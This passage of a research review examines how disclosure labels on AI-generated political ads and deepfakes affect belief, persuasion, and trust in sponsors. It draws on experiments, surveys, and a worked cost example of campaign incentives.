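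Campaign ads also differ from the experiments in who supplies the label. In the experiments, an unfamiliar account posted the image and the banner looked like a platform's warning. Campaign sponsors label their own ads, and viewers usually know who the sponsor is and whom the ad attacks. An admission from the sponsor might convince people more than a platform's judgement. But because campaigns have long used actors and re-enactments, viewers could also think the label only describes how the ad was made, and conclude that it dramatises something the opponent really said.

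### Whether partisans accept a label on a fake that suits them

Viewers who dislike the person in a deepfake have a reason to want it to be true. The 2020 experiments found that people judge political video partly by whom it helps, even when it is genuine. Barari and colleagues showed respondents real leaked footage of Barack Obama hinting at a deal with Russia's president after the election. Half of the Republicans thought it was authentic, compared with 20% of the Democrats. For a real clip of Trump urging caution during the pandemic, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. If people treat labels the same way, a label on an attack ad would not persuade the sponsor's supporters and would work mainly on people who already doubted the ad.

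The available tests suggest that people accept unwelcome corrections even from fact-checkers who don't share their politics. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), researchers attached warnings from openly partisan fact-checkers to news stories and asked people how accurate the stories were. Stories that suited the reader's politics had an average rating of 4.82 without a warning, 3.93 with a warning from a fact-checker who shared the reader's politics, and 4.08 with a warning from the other side. Belief in false stories fell by about a point whichever side issued the warning, and ratings of true stories did not change significantly.

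Wishful thinking alone also doesn't explain the results for the Biden videos. Republicans and people who disliked Biden were better than others at remembering which clips were fake, although many of the invented statements would have embarrassed him. Tenhundfeld and colleagues explain this with a theory that people scrutinise speakers more closely when they distrust them. If that holds for ads, a voter hostile to Ossoff might pay more attention to the label on the Collins video than one who likes him. But these participants were taking a memory test, with no election at stake.

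Studies of AI labels provide little evidence on whether the effect depends on a voter's politics. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no clear difference by ideology, but only 27 of their 877 participants placed themselves on the right. A direct test would randomly assign voters to see a deepfake of a real candidate with or without a label in the middle of a race, then compare the candidate's supporters with opponents.

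### How labels that say "false" compare

Unlike an AI disclosure, a fact-check label states that a claim is wrong, after someone has investigated it. Fact-check labels also have a much longer research record. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts, either without labels or with warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among people with little trust in fact-checkers, according to *Fact-checking works* (2024) by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports that the labels worked even for the respondents furthest to the right, and that the researchers saw no sign of a backfire.

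These results are encouraging for labels on unwelcome content, though some respondents may have changed their answers without changing their beliefs. Martel and Rand suggest that people may avoid saying they believe a labelled headline for fear of looking foolish. An anonymous survey reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it.

If 42 people in 100 believed a false post, a 27.6% cut would leave about 30 believing it after seeing the warning. On the rough conversion used earlier, October's "AI-Generated" label would leave about 37, and a combined AI and harm label about 29. So the best AI labels may work about as well as fact-checks, while the plain disclosure that most laws require probably does less. The only direct comparison is Wittenberg's October experiment, where "False" worked better than "AI-Generated" by a margin too small to rule out chance.

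The advantage of "False" may have been small partly because the researchers wrote that independent fact-checkers had reviewed the media but didn't explain what was wrong with the image. A label that identified the fabrication, such as "Jon Ossoff never said these words", would give viewers more specific information than either version, but none of these experiments tested one.

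## Whether the ad still influences people who know it is AI-made

A viewer can read the label, accept that the footage is synthetic and still think worse of the person in it. Whether that lasting influence is a mistake depends on whether the ad's case relied on the footage being real. A fabricated video of an official admitting that he took a bribe is not evidence against him, so any suspicion it leaves once the viewer knows it is fabricated is an error. But an ad's arguments for a higher minimum wage are just as good or bad when a synthetic narrator reads them as when an actor does, so a viewer who found them convincing has no reason to reject them after learning that the narrator is synthetic.

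People who can't check the statistics in an ad have to rely on whoever supplied them. Those who know that AI models sometimes invent figures may reasonably trust the statistics in an AI-made ad a little less, but the logic of the ad's argument is unchanged.

Real campaign ads often mix fabricated events with arguments, as the Collins video did with Ossoff's invented words and real vote. Asking people how warmly they feel towards Ossoff can't separate the effect of the words, which an ideal label would cancel, from the effect of the vote. Researchers avoid this problem by showing people only a fabricated event or only an argument. In their experiments, warnings removed a good part of the influence of fabricated events, though some remained. AI labels on arguments did not detectably reduce their influence.

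### Why people keep using information they know is false

Psychologists had studied the continued influence effect for decades before deepfakes existed. *Did he or didn't he* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical experiment. People read about a warehouse fire and learn that someone had stored flammable materials carelessly. The report later retracts this detail. When asked why the fire spread so quickly, people often still mention the flammable materials.

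One explanation is that people build a mental account of an event as they read, and a retraction leaves that account incomplete. Once the detail about flammable materials is retracted, the fire has no cause. Many people seem to prefer a complete account that is wrong to a correct one that is incomplete, so they keep using the retracted detail. They rely on it less when they are given another cause, such as arson.

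Another explanation is that people remember both the claim and its correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* adds that corrections usually have to repeat the falsehood, which makes it more familiar and easier to process, and people may take that ease as a sign that it is true. Labelled political ads are an extreme case because every airing repeats the whole fabrication alongside a one-line correction.

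In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the first explanation on 435 people. Participants read an invented news report about a waterworks that shut down after dead fish turned up in the water. The report blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals and then withdrew the accusation. The accusation and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned how credible each source was before reading its statement, and others only afterwards.

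Hey and colleagues found that a source's credibility affected people's final judgements only when they knew about it in advance. It largely worked by changing the account of events they formed while reading, as the first explanation predicts. If labels work in a similar way, a notice before or during a fabricated scene should have more effect than one at the end, such as the one the synthetic Dana Nessel spoke in the Michigan ad. This is an extrapolation, because the study varied the reputation of written sources and did not use video.

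The effect is less dependable when the false information concerns a person's character. Mickelberg and colleagues gave participants 27 statements about a man called John. Nearly all were dull, but one was damaging, such as a claim that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. Some participants later read a retraction. The retracted claim still lowered opinions of John in one of the three experiments, but participants discounted it completely in the other two.

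Political misinformation may keep more of its influence after a correction. Mickelberg and colleagues cite work by Emily Thorson in which people read that an invented candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon. Those who then read a correction still rated the candidate lower, but only if the candidate belonged to the party they opposed. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that a retracted claim is more likely to persist when it fits what people already believe. Campaigns choose their attacks with this in mind. The line about Instagram, for example, fit an existing picture of Democrats as out of touch with farmers.

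### A fabricated confession with a warning in front of it

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, applied this research to video. They made their own deepfakes so that no participant could have seen them before. Many label studies lack a comparison group of people who never received the false information, but Clark and Lewandowsky included one in their first two experiments.

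In those two experiments, 175 and 275 Americans watched a one-minute clip, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a local government official called John Carter admits taking a bribe. The control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Some of those who saw the deepfake first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read a generic warning that told them to be aware that deepfakes exist. Both warnings included a short definition of a deepfake.

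Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The table gives the main results of the second experiment.

| What participants saw | People | Average guilt rating | Average rating of the video as a deepfake | Judged Carter guilty and cited the video |
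|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, with the confession drowned out | 48 | −0.29 | 0.00 | 5 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 37 | 2.14 | 0.27 | 32 |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 40 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 25 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 34 | 0.62 | 1.88 | 16 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points, from −0.29 to 2.14. The specific warning lowered the rating by 1.52 points, removing about 63% of the effect. Nearly half of the people who read that warning still judged Carter guilty based on the video.

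The estimate that the warning removed 63% of the effect is imprecise because the groups were small. The warned group still differed from the control group by 0.91 points, which is unlikely to be chance, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.6 points. If the full effect was 2.43 points, the warning could have removed between about a third and nine-tenths of it.

The generic warning lowered the guilt rating almost as far, to 0.73, without making the video seem any more fake. Reminding people that deepfakes exist apparently made them less willing to convict anyone on video evidence, whatever they thought of this video. The warning also lowered the rating among people who watched a genuine recording of the scene, from 2.18 to 1.49. A lower guilt rating therefore doesn't prove that viewers took in the message that a particular video was false. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic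 warnings because such warnings could make people cynical about video in general.

### Whether the leftover suspicion is really an error

Some of the remaining influence could come from people who rejected the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky also looked only at those who said the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who read the specific warning said this. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for the whole warned group and well above the control group's −0.40. Twenty-eight of the 52 relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. Warned viewers as a whole also thought him less suitable for public office than the control group did, an effect closer to what a campaign would want from an attack ad.

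The 52 people who "knew" the video was fake probably include some who only leaned towards thinking so, because Clark and Lewandowsky pooled "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" when they sorted the answers by the reasons people gave. A viewer who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a confession is genuine is right to keep some suspicion of the man confessing. Part of the video's remaining influence could therefore be sensible doubt about the warning.

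Clark and Lewandowsky raise another difficulty. John Carter does not exist, so participants were judging a fictional character from a video that was fake even within the fiction. Film viewers readily conclude that a character committed a murder, although they know that nobody died. Some participants may have accepted the bribe as part of the story in the same way, losing track of whether the warning meant that the video was fake within the story or only that the story was fictional. The written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule it out.

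The third experiment used newer technology and a different story, in which a vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed that someone had seen her eating meat. An AI video generator trained on three minutes of footage of the actor made the fake version. The participants were 223 British people. Of those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 49 of 56 believed the story because of the video, compared with 28 of 50 who had read the specific warning. There was no control group this time, so the share of the effect that the warning removed is unknown. Still, the result makes it less likely that the earlier findings were due to something peculiar to the bribery clip.

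In all three experiments, most of the people who recognised the deepfake gave something about the video itself, such as visual flaws, as the reason. Fewer mentioned the warning. In the third experiment, 30 people read the specific warning and recognised the fake, of whom 24 pointed to the video and six to the warning. A more polished fake would give viewers less evidence of their own to back up the label, so they might trust it less.

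### An accusation in place of a confession

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) is the larger test. Each of its two experiments had 1,250 British participants, about 250 per group. It is not an independent check, because Clark and Lewandowsky are among its co-authors.

Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run crash that had badly injured a woman. In it, a local politician, Christian Whittaker, complained about dangerous roads and promised that the police would catch the driver. Most participants then watched a deepfake in which a woman on a podcast says she saw Whittaker at the wheel. Half of them first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely false. The warning stayed on screen by itself for at least five seconds. The control group read only the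 briefing.

In both experiments, the warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt but left them well above the control group's. Spearing and colleagues show the group averages only in charts, but their test statistics allow rough estimates. In the first experiment, the warning reduced guilt scores by about 0.76 SD, around 40% of what the deepfake had added. That is less than the 63% in the bribery study, but within that estimate's wide margin of error.

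The warning did not work better with a less credible witness, contrary to what the researchers had expected. In the first experiment, they gave the same woman either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier work had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. The Indian-accented version was more convincing. The researchers suspect that British listeners notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily when the accent is familiar.

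In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. When the voiceover presented her as a doctor, the warning removed roughly a third of the deepfake's effect. When it discredited her, the deepfake had less effect even without the warning, and the warning removed only about a fifth of that smaller effect. With both the warning and the discrediting introduction, the deepfake kept about half of its full effect, and guilt ratings stayed about one standard deviation above those of people who had never heard the accusation.

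Some of that leftover influence may come from the way the researchers measured it. In the first experiment, part of the guilt score came from participants' written summaries of events. Those who wrote that there were unconfirmed claims about a politician scored halfway between those who blamed Whittaker and those who left him out, so someone who reported an accusation without endorsing it counted as partly influenced. The researchers dropped the written answers in the second experiment and still found a large remaining effect, so the scoring explains at most some of it.

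Spearing and colleagues favour the explanation that a false video keeps its influence when rejecting it leaves a gap in the viewer's account of events. The briefing describes a crime but names no culprit. The deepfake supplies one, and the warning discredits that answer without offering another. Rejecting most attack ads leaves no such gap, so their effect may be easier to cancel. For example, a viewer of the Collins video who learns that Ossoff never mentioned Instagram has nothing left to explain.

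Spearing and colleagues suggest testing whether warnings work better when they explain why someone made the fake. The warnings in these experiments did not say who made it or why. An ad that names its sponsor already gives viewers most of that explanation, because they can see that a rival campaign paid for it, so warnings on campaign ads may also work better for this reason.

In other respects, the experiments gave labels a better chance of working than a campaign would. Participants read the warning on its own screen before the video, and it used the word "deepfake" and defined it. Most disclaimers are smaller, appear while the ad is running and say only that AI made or altered something. If a full-screen warning leaves half or more of a fabricated accusation's influence in place, a typical disclaimer probably leaves more.

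### Real politicians and the passage of a week

John Carter and Christian Whittaker had no reputation before the experiments began. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and colleagues, instead used deepfakes of politicians whom people already knew. One showed Nancy Pelosi, and another, made for Dutch participants, showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extremist speech against immigrants. The researchers surveyed participants at the start, two days later and again three days after that.

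Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that participants in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician, while opponents' opinions were already low and had little room to fall. Views on the underlying issues did not change. Americans who watched the fake Pelosi sympathise with the Capitol rioters did not become more sympathetic to the rioters themselves.

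The fact-checks that reduced belief in the videos came straight after them and rebutted their statements point by point, but did not repair the politicians' reputations. A general media literacy lesson before the video had almost no effect on either belief or reputations.

Many viewers already doubted the videos, so the fact-check may have changed few minds about their authenticity and had little chance to undo any harm. The result therefore doesn't prove that fakes damage reputations whether or not people believe them. Petrova gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell how far belief fell or how large the harm was.

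The harm had largely faded by the final survey, but this is less reassuring about a campaign than about a single clip. American participants who saw the Pelosi video twice thought worse of her than those who saw it once, and campaigns pay to show an ad many times, right up to the vote. A deepfake that appeared in the last two days of a race could influence votes without having a lasting effect.

In Dan's experiment with fake videos of invented scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice, journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. The type of accusation may explain why fact-checks helped there and not in the Pelosi study. A fact-check can establish that a bribe never happened, which clears the politician of what the video alleged. The Pelosi and Buma videos showed a familiar person being offensive rather than alleging a hidden act, and that image may linger after viewers learn that it is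 synthetic. No experiment has compared the two kinds of deepfake with the same correction, so this remains a guess.

### When the ad makes an argument

If learning that AI wrote an argument made it less persuasive, the effect should be clearest on subjects people have not thought much about. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect on such subjects in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each of their 1,601 American participants read a message of about 100 words on one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes or making social media platforms liable for harmful posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told one group that the author was an expert AI model, told another that it was a human policy expert, and did not tell the rest who the author was.

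Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. On average, their ratings moved 9.74 points towards the position the message argued for. The shift was 9.44 points with the AI label and 9.35 with no label. After adjusting for the policy and for people's starting views, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they wanted to share it.

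About 95% of participants told that a machine or a human expert had written the message accepted this or had not questioned who wrote it until they were asked in the survey. Excluding the rest barely changed the comparison between the AI label and no label, so participants had not simply missed the label.

At the low end of the interval, the label reduced persuasion by 1.73 points, or about 18% of the shift that the unlabelled message produced. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a label that removes more than about a fifth of an argument's force. If AI labels weakened arguments as much as the specific warning weakened John Carter's confession, persuasion would have fallen by about six points, and Gallegos and colleagues would almost certainly have detected the drop.

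The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of three points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Reliably detecting a one-point difference would take about seven times as many participants, or roughly 11,000.

The label was also unusually flattering. Gallegos and colleagues described the author as an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy, which no state requires a campaign to do. A bare "generated using artificial intelligence" might put readers off more. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately chose issues on which few people hold firm views, so the messages had plenty of influence that a label could have reduced. The only difference they found between kinds of people was that older participants were less persuaded by messages labelled as AI-written than by those labelled as human-written. This comparison doesn't show how older participants would have reacted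 to an unlabelled message.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a plainer notice naming ChatGPT led readers to rate an article as less accurate but did not lower their support for universal basic income. Based on the p-value, any effect on support was probably within a narrow range, from a fall of 0.11 points to a rise of 0.06 on the five-point scale. The researchers suggest that support for a policy depends on settled political leanings, while information about an article's source more easily changes how people judge the article.

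However, those numbers from their study are weaker evidence about persuasion than they seem. Every participant read the article, so it's unclear whether it changed anyone's support. If it didn't, the label had no persuasion to undo. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after, so they have stronger evidence that AI labels don't change how persuasive arguments are.

Clark and Lewandowsky cite related research, co-written by Lewandowsky, in which warning people that a political message had been tailored to them did not significantly reduce its persuasiveness. In both cases, people seem to have judged the message by its content.

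Disclosure rules have not failed just because labelled ads still influence people. A campaign that uses a synthetic voice to read a fair argument has not deceived anyone about the policy, and viewers have no reason to discard what they learned. But the ads' continued influence does weaken the hope that labels will protect voters from AI's ability to produce persuasive political messages cheaply and in large numbers. A hundred labelled messages may persuade a voter about as much as a hundred unlabelled ones.

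### How much influence there is to remove

A label can only reduce whatever influence an ad has, and ordinary political ads have very little. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck pooled 59 experiments in which about 34,000 people watched ads from the 2016 American presidential campaign. On average, an ad moved a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by less than one percentage point. Attack ads were not noticeably more persuasive than positive ones, and the effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

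That shift in favourability is a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 100, so a warning that removed 63% of it would restore less than one point. An effect on votes would be even harder to measure. If an ad changed the vote of one person in a hundred and a label halved that effect, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When a label experiment finds no effect on voting intentions, the most likely reason is that it had far too few participants to detect one.

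A deepfake could have a larger effect than the average ordinary ad. The experiments behind that average tested real presidential ads, many of them about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and most Americans had already made up their minds about both. The messages in Gallegos and colleagues' study moved people by nearly ten points because few people had settled views on the subjects. John Carter's confession and the accusation against Christian Whittaker had large effects for much the same reason, since participants knew almost nothing else about either man.

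A fabricated confession is likely to do the most damage in a race for county commission or a state legislature, where many voters have never heard the candidate speak. Because the ad's influence is greater there, a label could also reduce it by more. A voter who has watched Ossoff for years can weigh one fake clip against everything else they have seen of him, but a voter new to a candidate may have only the clip and its label to go on.

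## How a label changes opinion of the candidate who ran the ad

In the New York University experiment, labeling an attack ad changed opinions of the candidate who ran it but not of the candidate it attacked. A label could change opinions of both, since a voter who knows the target only from the ad may know just as little about the sponsor. Brennen, Shelby Lake, Allison Lazard and Amanda Reid released the results in October 2024.

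The ads for invented county commission candidates carried Michigan's label, Florida's label or no label, and appeared to come from a Republican, a Democrat or someone with no clear party. Participants rated the candidate's appeal and trustworthiness and the ad's accuracy, and said whether they would like, share or flag the ad on social media. According to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, which summarises a Washington Post report, more than 1,000 people took part, and the researchers also asked participants how likely they were to vote for each candidate.

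Participants found sponsors less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads carried a label, and were more willing to flag those ads. The labels hurt sponsors whether the use of AI was harmless or deceptive. Brennen told Marketplace that the effects were "honestly pretty small", but neither the interview nor the news reports give the size of the fall in trust, appeal or voting intentions. If as many as 37% of viewers missed the labels and their opinions did not change, the average fall among those who noticed the labels was about 1.6 times the average for all viewers.

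The result for attack ads surprised Brennen most. Without a label, participants rated the attacker and the target about equally. With a label, the target's ratings stayed the same and the attacker's fell significantly, which the team called a "backfire effect". The label didn't repair any damage the ad may have done to the target's reputation. Brennen describes no group that rated the candidates without seeing an ad, so the experiment can't show whether the ad did any damage.

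The labels lowered ratings of candidates from the viewer's own party and of candidates with no party, but not necessarily those of opponents. The researchers had expected viewers to punish opponents most. Brennen's explanation is that participants already rated opponents so low that their ratings had little room to fall. He thinks the penalty from a candidate's own party matters more than its size suggests, because ads rarely change anyone's vote but can help a candidate raise money and turn out supporters.

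The difference between parties is less certain than the overall penalty. If the team divided 1,000 people evenly among three label conditions and three party versions, each combination had about 110 people, and splitting them by their own party makes the groups smaller still. With groups that small, the team could easily have missed a modest fall in ratings of opponents.

The team also asked what the law should require. Participants gave the least support to requiring labels only on deceptive uses, the approach most states had taken. People in both parties preferred a label whenever an ad used AI, even for a harmless purpose.

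### Whether later studies found the same penalty

Two later experiments found effects in the same direction. Matthew Dempsey's 2026 study, cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, found that voters thought candidates less authentic and less trustworthy when told that the candidates' campaign materials involved AI. The consultants' association found that approval of a mock mayoral ad dropped when it carried a disclaimer. Neither experiment tested real candidates, and the association measured reactions to the message more than to the candidate.

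The main evidence against a penalty comes from a study of real parties, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024). Its 4,451 American participants were split almost equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, others read about deceptive AI use by Republican candidates, and a control group received no information. Both Democrats and Republicans saw a clearer violation of campaign norms when they read about their own side. But neither they nor independents significantly lowered their opinion of either party, and equivalence tests ruled out a substantial shift.

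The two findings are compatible because one concerns a candidate and the other concerns parties. People can easily come to think worse of an unknown county commission candidate, while most Americans formed their opinions of the Democratic and Republican parties long ago. People may also blame the candidate without blaming the party. And Jungherr and colleagues used short written descriptions instead of labelled ads, which they accept may understate the effect of repeated exposure. The effect on a well-known senator probably falls somewhere in between, but neither study tested one.

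There is less evidence from outside the United States, and it concerns news outlets, not candidates. In the British news-picture experiment by Adena and colleagues, average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little. Readers deciding whether to subscribe to a newsletter may care much less about a synthetic illustration than voters care about a synthetic speech.

In MediaScience's test of commercial ads, none of the four label formats reduced any measure of the ads' performance, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. The research company concluded that disclosure doesn't hurt well-made ads. Viewers may be more forgiving of a synthetic scene in a car ad because they don't expect it to show a real event, whereas a political ad asks them to trust a person.

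These studies use such different ads, labels and questions that they can't show whether the penalty has grown or shrunk as AI ads have become common. Polls suggest that the distrust of AI behind the penalty remains. In a May 2026 survey by Siena University and The New York Times, reported by FiftyPlusOne, 35% of registered voters called AI "mostly bad" and 16% "mostly good".

### Punishing deception or taxing AI

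Supporters of disclosure rules can read the sponsor penalty as a sign that the rules work, since it gives candidates a reason not to fabricate an opponent's words. This argument assumes that labels appear mainly on deceptive ads, that viewers are reacting to the deception, and that campaigns can't avoid the penalty by leaving off the label.

Campaign consultants tend to see disclosure rules as a penalty for using an ordinary tool. They assume that labels also appear on harmless material, that viewers think less of the sponsor however the AI was used, and that campaigns willing to break the rule escape the penalty. If all three are true, a candidate who admits to using a synthetic narrator loses support to one who hides a deepfake.

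Florida requires a label on all uses of generative AI in political ads, while Michigan requires one only on deceptive uses. An honest campaign in Michigan can use a synthetic narrator without a label, so the critics' argument that labels penalize honest campaigns applies mostly to rules like Florida's. Participants in the New York experiment preferred broad rules like Florida's.

The evidence on what viewers are punishing favours the critics. In New York, labels hurt the sponsors of harmless ads too. The disclaimer also lowered approval of the consultants' AI-free ad, but that doesn't show that an existing law treated anyone unfairly, because no law requires a label on an ad without AI. In a non-political experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found an "AI penalty" on written messages, whether AI had written all of the text or only assisted.

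People dislike many campaign uses of AI, but they object to some more than others. Jungherr and colleagues asked 1,199 Americans about fifteen campaign practices. About 68% thought using deepfakes to attack an opponent violated campaign norms, compared with 57% for benign deepfakes and 55% for using AI to write campaign material.

A majority therefore objected even to uses that consultants consider harmless. If voters care whether a campaign uses AI at all, a label gives them information they want, and a candidate who loses their support because of it has no obvious reason to complain. The candidate has a stronger complaint when viewers misread "created with generative AI" to mean that the ad's claims are false, because they are then punishing the candidate for something the candidate didn't do.

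### When hiding the AI pays

Whether the penalty deters deepfakes also depends on what else a campaign could do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate for a state legislature would pay up to $50,000 for the votes gained from an unlabelled deepfake attacking the opponent, and up to $40,000 for those gained from an ordinary attack ad. A label would reduce the deepfake's value by $15,000, to $35,000, because viewers would trust the sponsor less. If the candidate hides the AI and someone proves it before election day, they pay a $5,000 fine and bad press does $20,000 of damage.

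| Choice | Value if the chance of being caught is 10% | Value if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Run the deepfake without a label | $47,500 | $37,500 |
| Run an ordinary attack ad | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Run the deepfake with a label | $35,000 | $35,000 |

When the chance of being caught is 10%, hiding the AI has an expected cost of only $2,500, so the candidate hides it. Above 40%, the ordinary ad becomes the better choice, and the rule would deter a deepfake without any voter reading a label. At a 10% chance, the fine would have to rise to $80,000 to have the same effect. A larger sponsor penalty would not help, because it only makes labelling less attractive.

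The outcome changes if the label costs the sponsor only $5,000, which may be closer to the small effects in the New York experiment. The labelled deepfake is then worth $45,000, more than the ordinary ad. The candidate still hides the AI if the chance of being caught is below 20%. Above that, they run the deepfake with the label. A label cost that small can't stop deepfakes, but it makes disclosure easier to accept.

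By the same arithmetic, a rule that covers every use of AI can discourage harmless uses first. Suppose a campaign could save $3,000 by using a synthetic narrator instead of an actor to read a fair script. With the same fine and bad press, hiding the AI pays only if the chance of being caught is below 12%. If that chance is between 12% and 40%, the rule would lead the campaign to hire the actor but would not stop the deepfake.

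Campaigns are more likely to be caught hiding some uses of AI than others. Ossoff knew at once that he had never mentioned Instagram, but hardly anyone outside a campaign can tell whether a person or AI read a script. Harmless uses may therefore be the easiest to hide, and if so, the rule hurts the campaigns that comply out of principle.

*The disclosure dilemma* (2025) offers some evidence about what happens when hidden AI use is revealed, though from public health messages. In its experiment with 1,500 people, admitting to AI use at the start made the message less credible but preserved trust in the institution that sent it. When the audience learned of the AI only afterwards, trust in the institution fell substantially. But people who weren't told didn't suspect that AI had produced the professional-quality messages. If political ads work the same way, a campaign that hid its use of AI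 would lose substantial trust if exposed, but viewers would be unlikely to detect the AI themselves.

Candidates who are caught aren't always punished either. In New York, state Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad from a Republican campaign for governor that allegedly lacked the required label. The Republican called the ad satire, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). A ruling after the election also comes too late to lose a candidate votes. Without the $20,000 of bad press in the example, the expected cost of hiding the AI at a 10% chance of being caught falls to $500.

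Outside groups have even less to lose from a label. In June 2026, Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with Trump, announced it would spend six figures to air an ad in Texas in which an AI-generated Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things". The New York experiment tested ads from candidates, who need voters to like them. A group that isn't on the ballot can tolerate distrust that would hurt a candidate, unless viewers blame the candidate it supports.

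### What consultants say and what campaigns do

The consultants' association, AAPC, quickly took up the New York results. In October 2024, it told its members that AI could produce persuasive ads but that "labeling requirements might limit the impact". It cited a test by Higher Ground Labs in which teams with AI expertise made ads as persuasive as those of human-only teams. Unlabelled AI is therefore attractive to campaigns, since it saves money without weakening the ad.

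AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 213 of the association's members. According to FiftyPlusOne, 68% of Republican consultants thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI if the campaign disclosed it, compared with 56% of Democratic and 41% of nonpartisan consultants. Without disclosure, the figures fell to 20%, 11% and 6%. In a survey this small, the gap between Republicans and Democrats on undisclosed ads could easily be due to chance, but the fall in all three groups is too large to be.

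Most consultants say they object to hiding AI. But the survey question was about ethics, and consultants who think concealment is wrong might still do it under pressure or work for a client who insists on it. Only 15% said generating creative content had been a valuable use of AI. Possible reasons include fear of labels, poor results, and AI being more useful for other work.

Given the penalty, practitioners who use the technology need "to be really thoughtful", Julie Sweet of the consultants' association told Campaigns & Elections. The growing number of AI ads in 2026 suggests that many campaigns either expect little harm or have other aims. FiftyPlusOne speculates that the ads are meant for online influencers who already support the candidate and whose sharing can bring in donations and followers. Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, became nationally known partly through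 AI videos, many of them made by fans. If campaigns mainly want attention, a modest loss of trust among other voters may not deter them. However, in the New York experiment, the penalty appeared among the sponsor's own party, the people such videos are meant to excite.

Campaigns' behaviour gives only a rough indication of whether the laws deter AI use. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* ran AI detectors on text and images from the websites, emails and X posts of candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. The researchers compared candidates before and after their state's law took effect, and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. Across all offices, they detected no difference in how much AI content campaigns produced. Candidates for federal office used modestly less under a law, but the researchers caution that this doesn't prove the law caused the drop. The estimate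 for state candidates was nearly as large as the federal one but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The study left out video, where the most damaging deepfakes appear, and counted all AI content, although most of the laws cover only deceptive material. A law could therefore have stopped some deepfakes without changing these totals. Incumbents produced about 20% less AI content than challengers, perhaps because their established reputations give them more to lose, or because they have experienced staff and less need for cheap content.

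## What labels do to trust in genuine and unlabelled material

Labels may also change how people judge ads and recordings that don't carry one, most of which are genuine. Researchers worry about three side effects that are easy to confuse. Suppose a voter in Georgia sees the labelled Collins video and then the unlabelled clip of Ossoff receiving beauty treatments. If she believes the clip is real because it has no label, that is implied authenticity. If she watches genuine footage of an Ossoff speech and suspects that AI made it, that is general scepticism. The third side effect, the liar's dividend, occurs when a candidate is recorded accepting a bribe, calls the genuine recording a deepfake, and keeps votes he would otherwise have lost.

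Implied authenticity raises belief in unlabelled material, while general scepticism lowers it, so averaging across all unlabelled items could hide both effects. Researchers have to ask about genuine and fake items separately.

### What people infer from a missing label

The idea of implied authenticity comes from research on fact-checks. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) observed in *The Implied Truth Effect* that inventing a false story is much easier than checking one, so fact-checkers will never reach most false stories. A headline without a warning may therefore be true or just unchecked. Readers who assume that someone has checked it will trust it more than they should.

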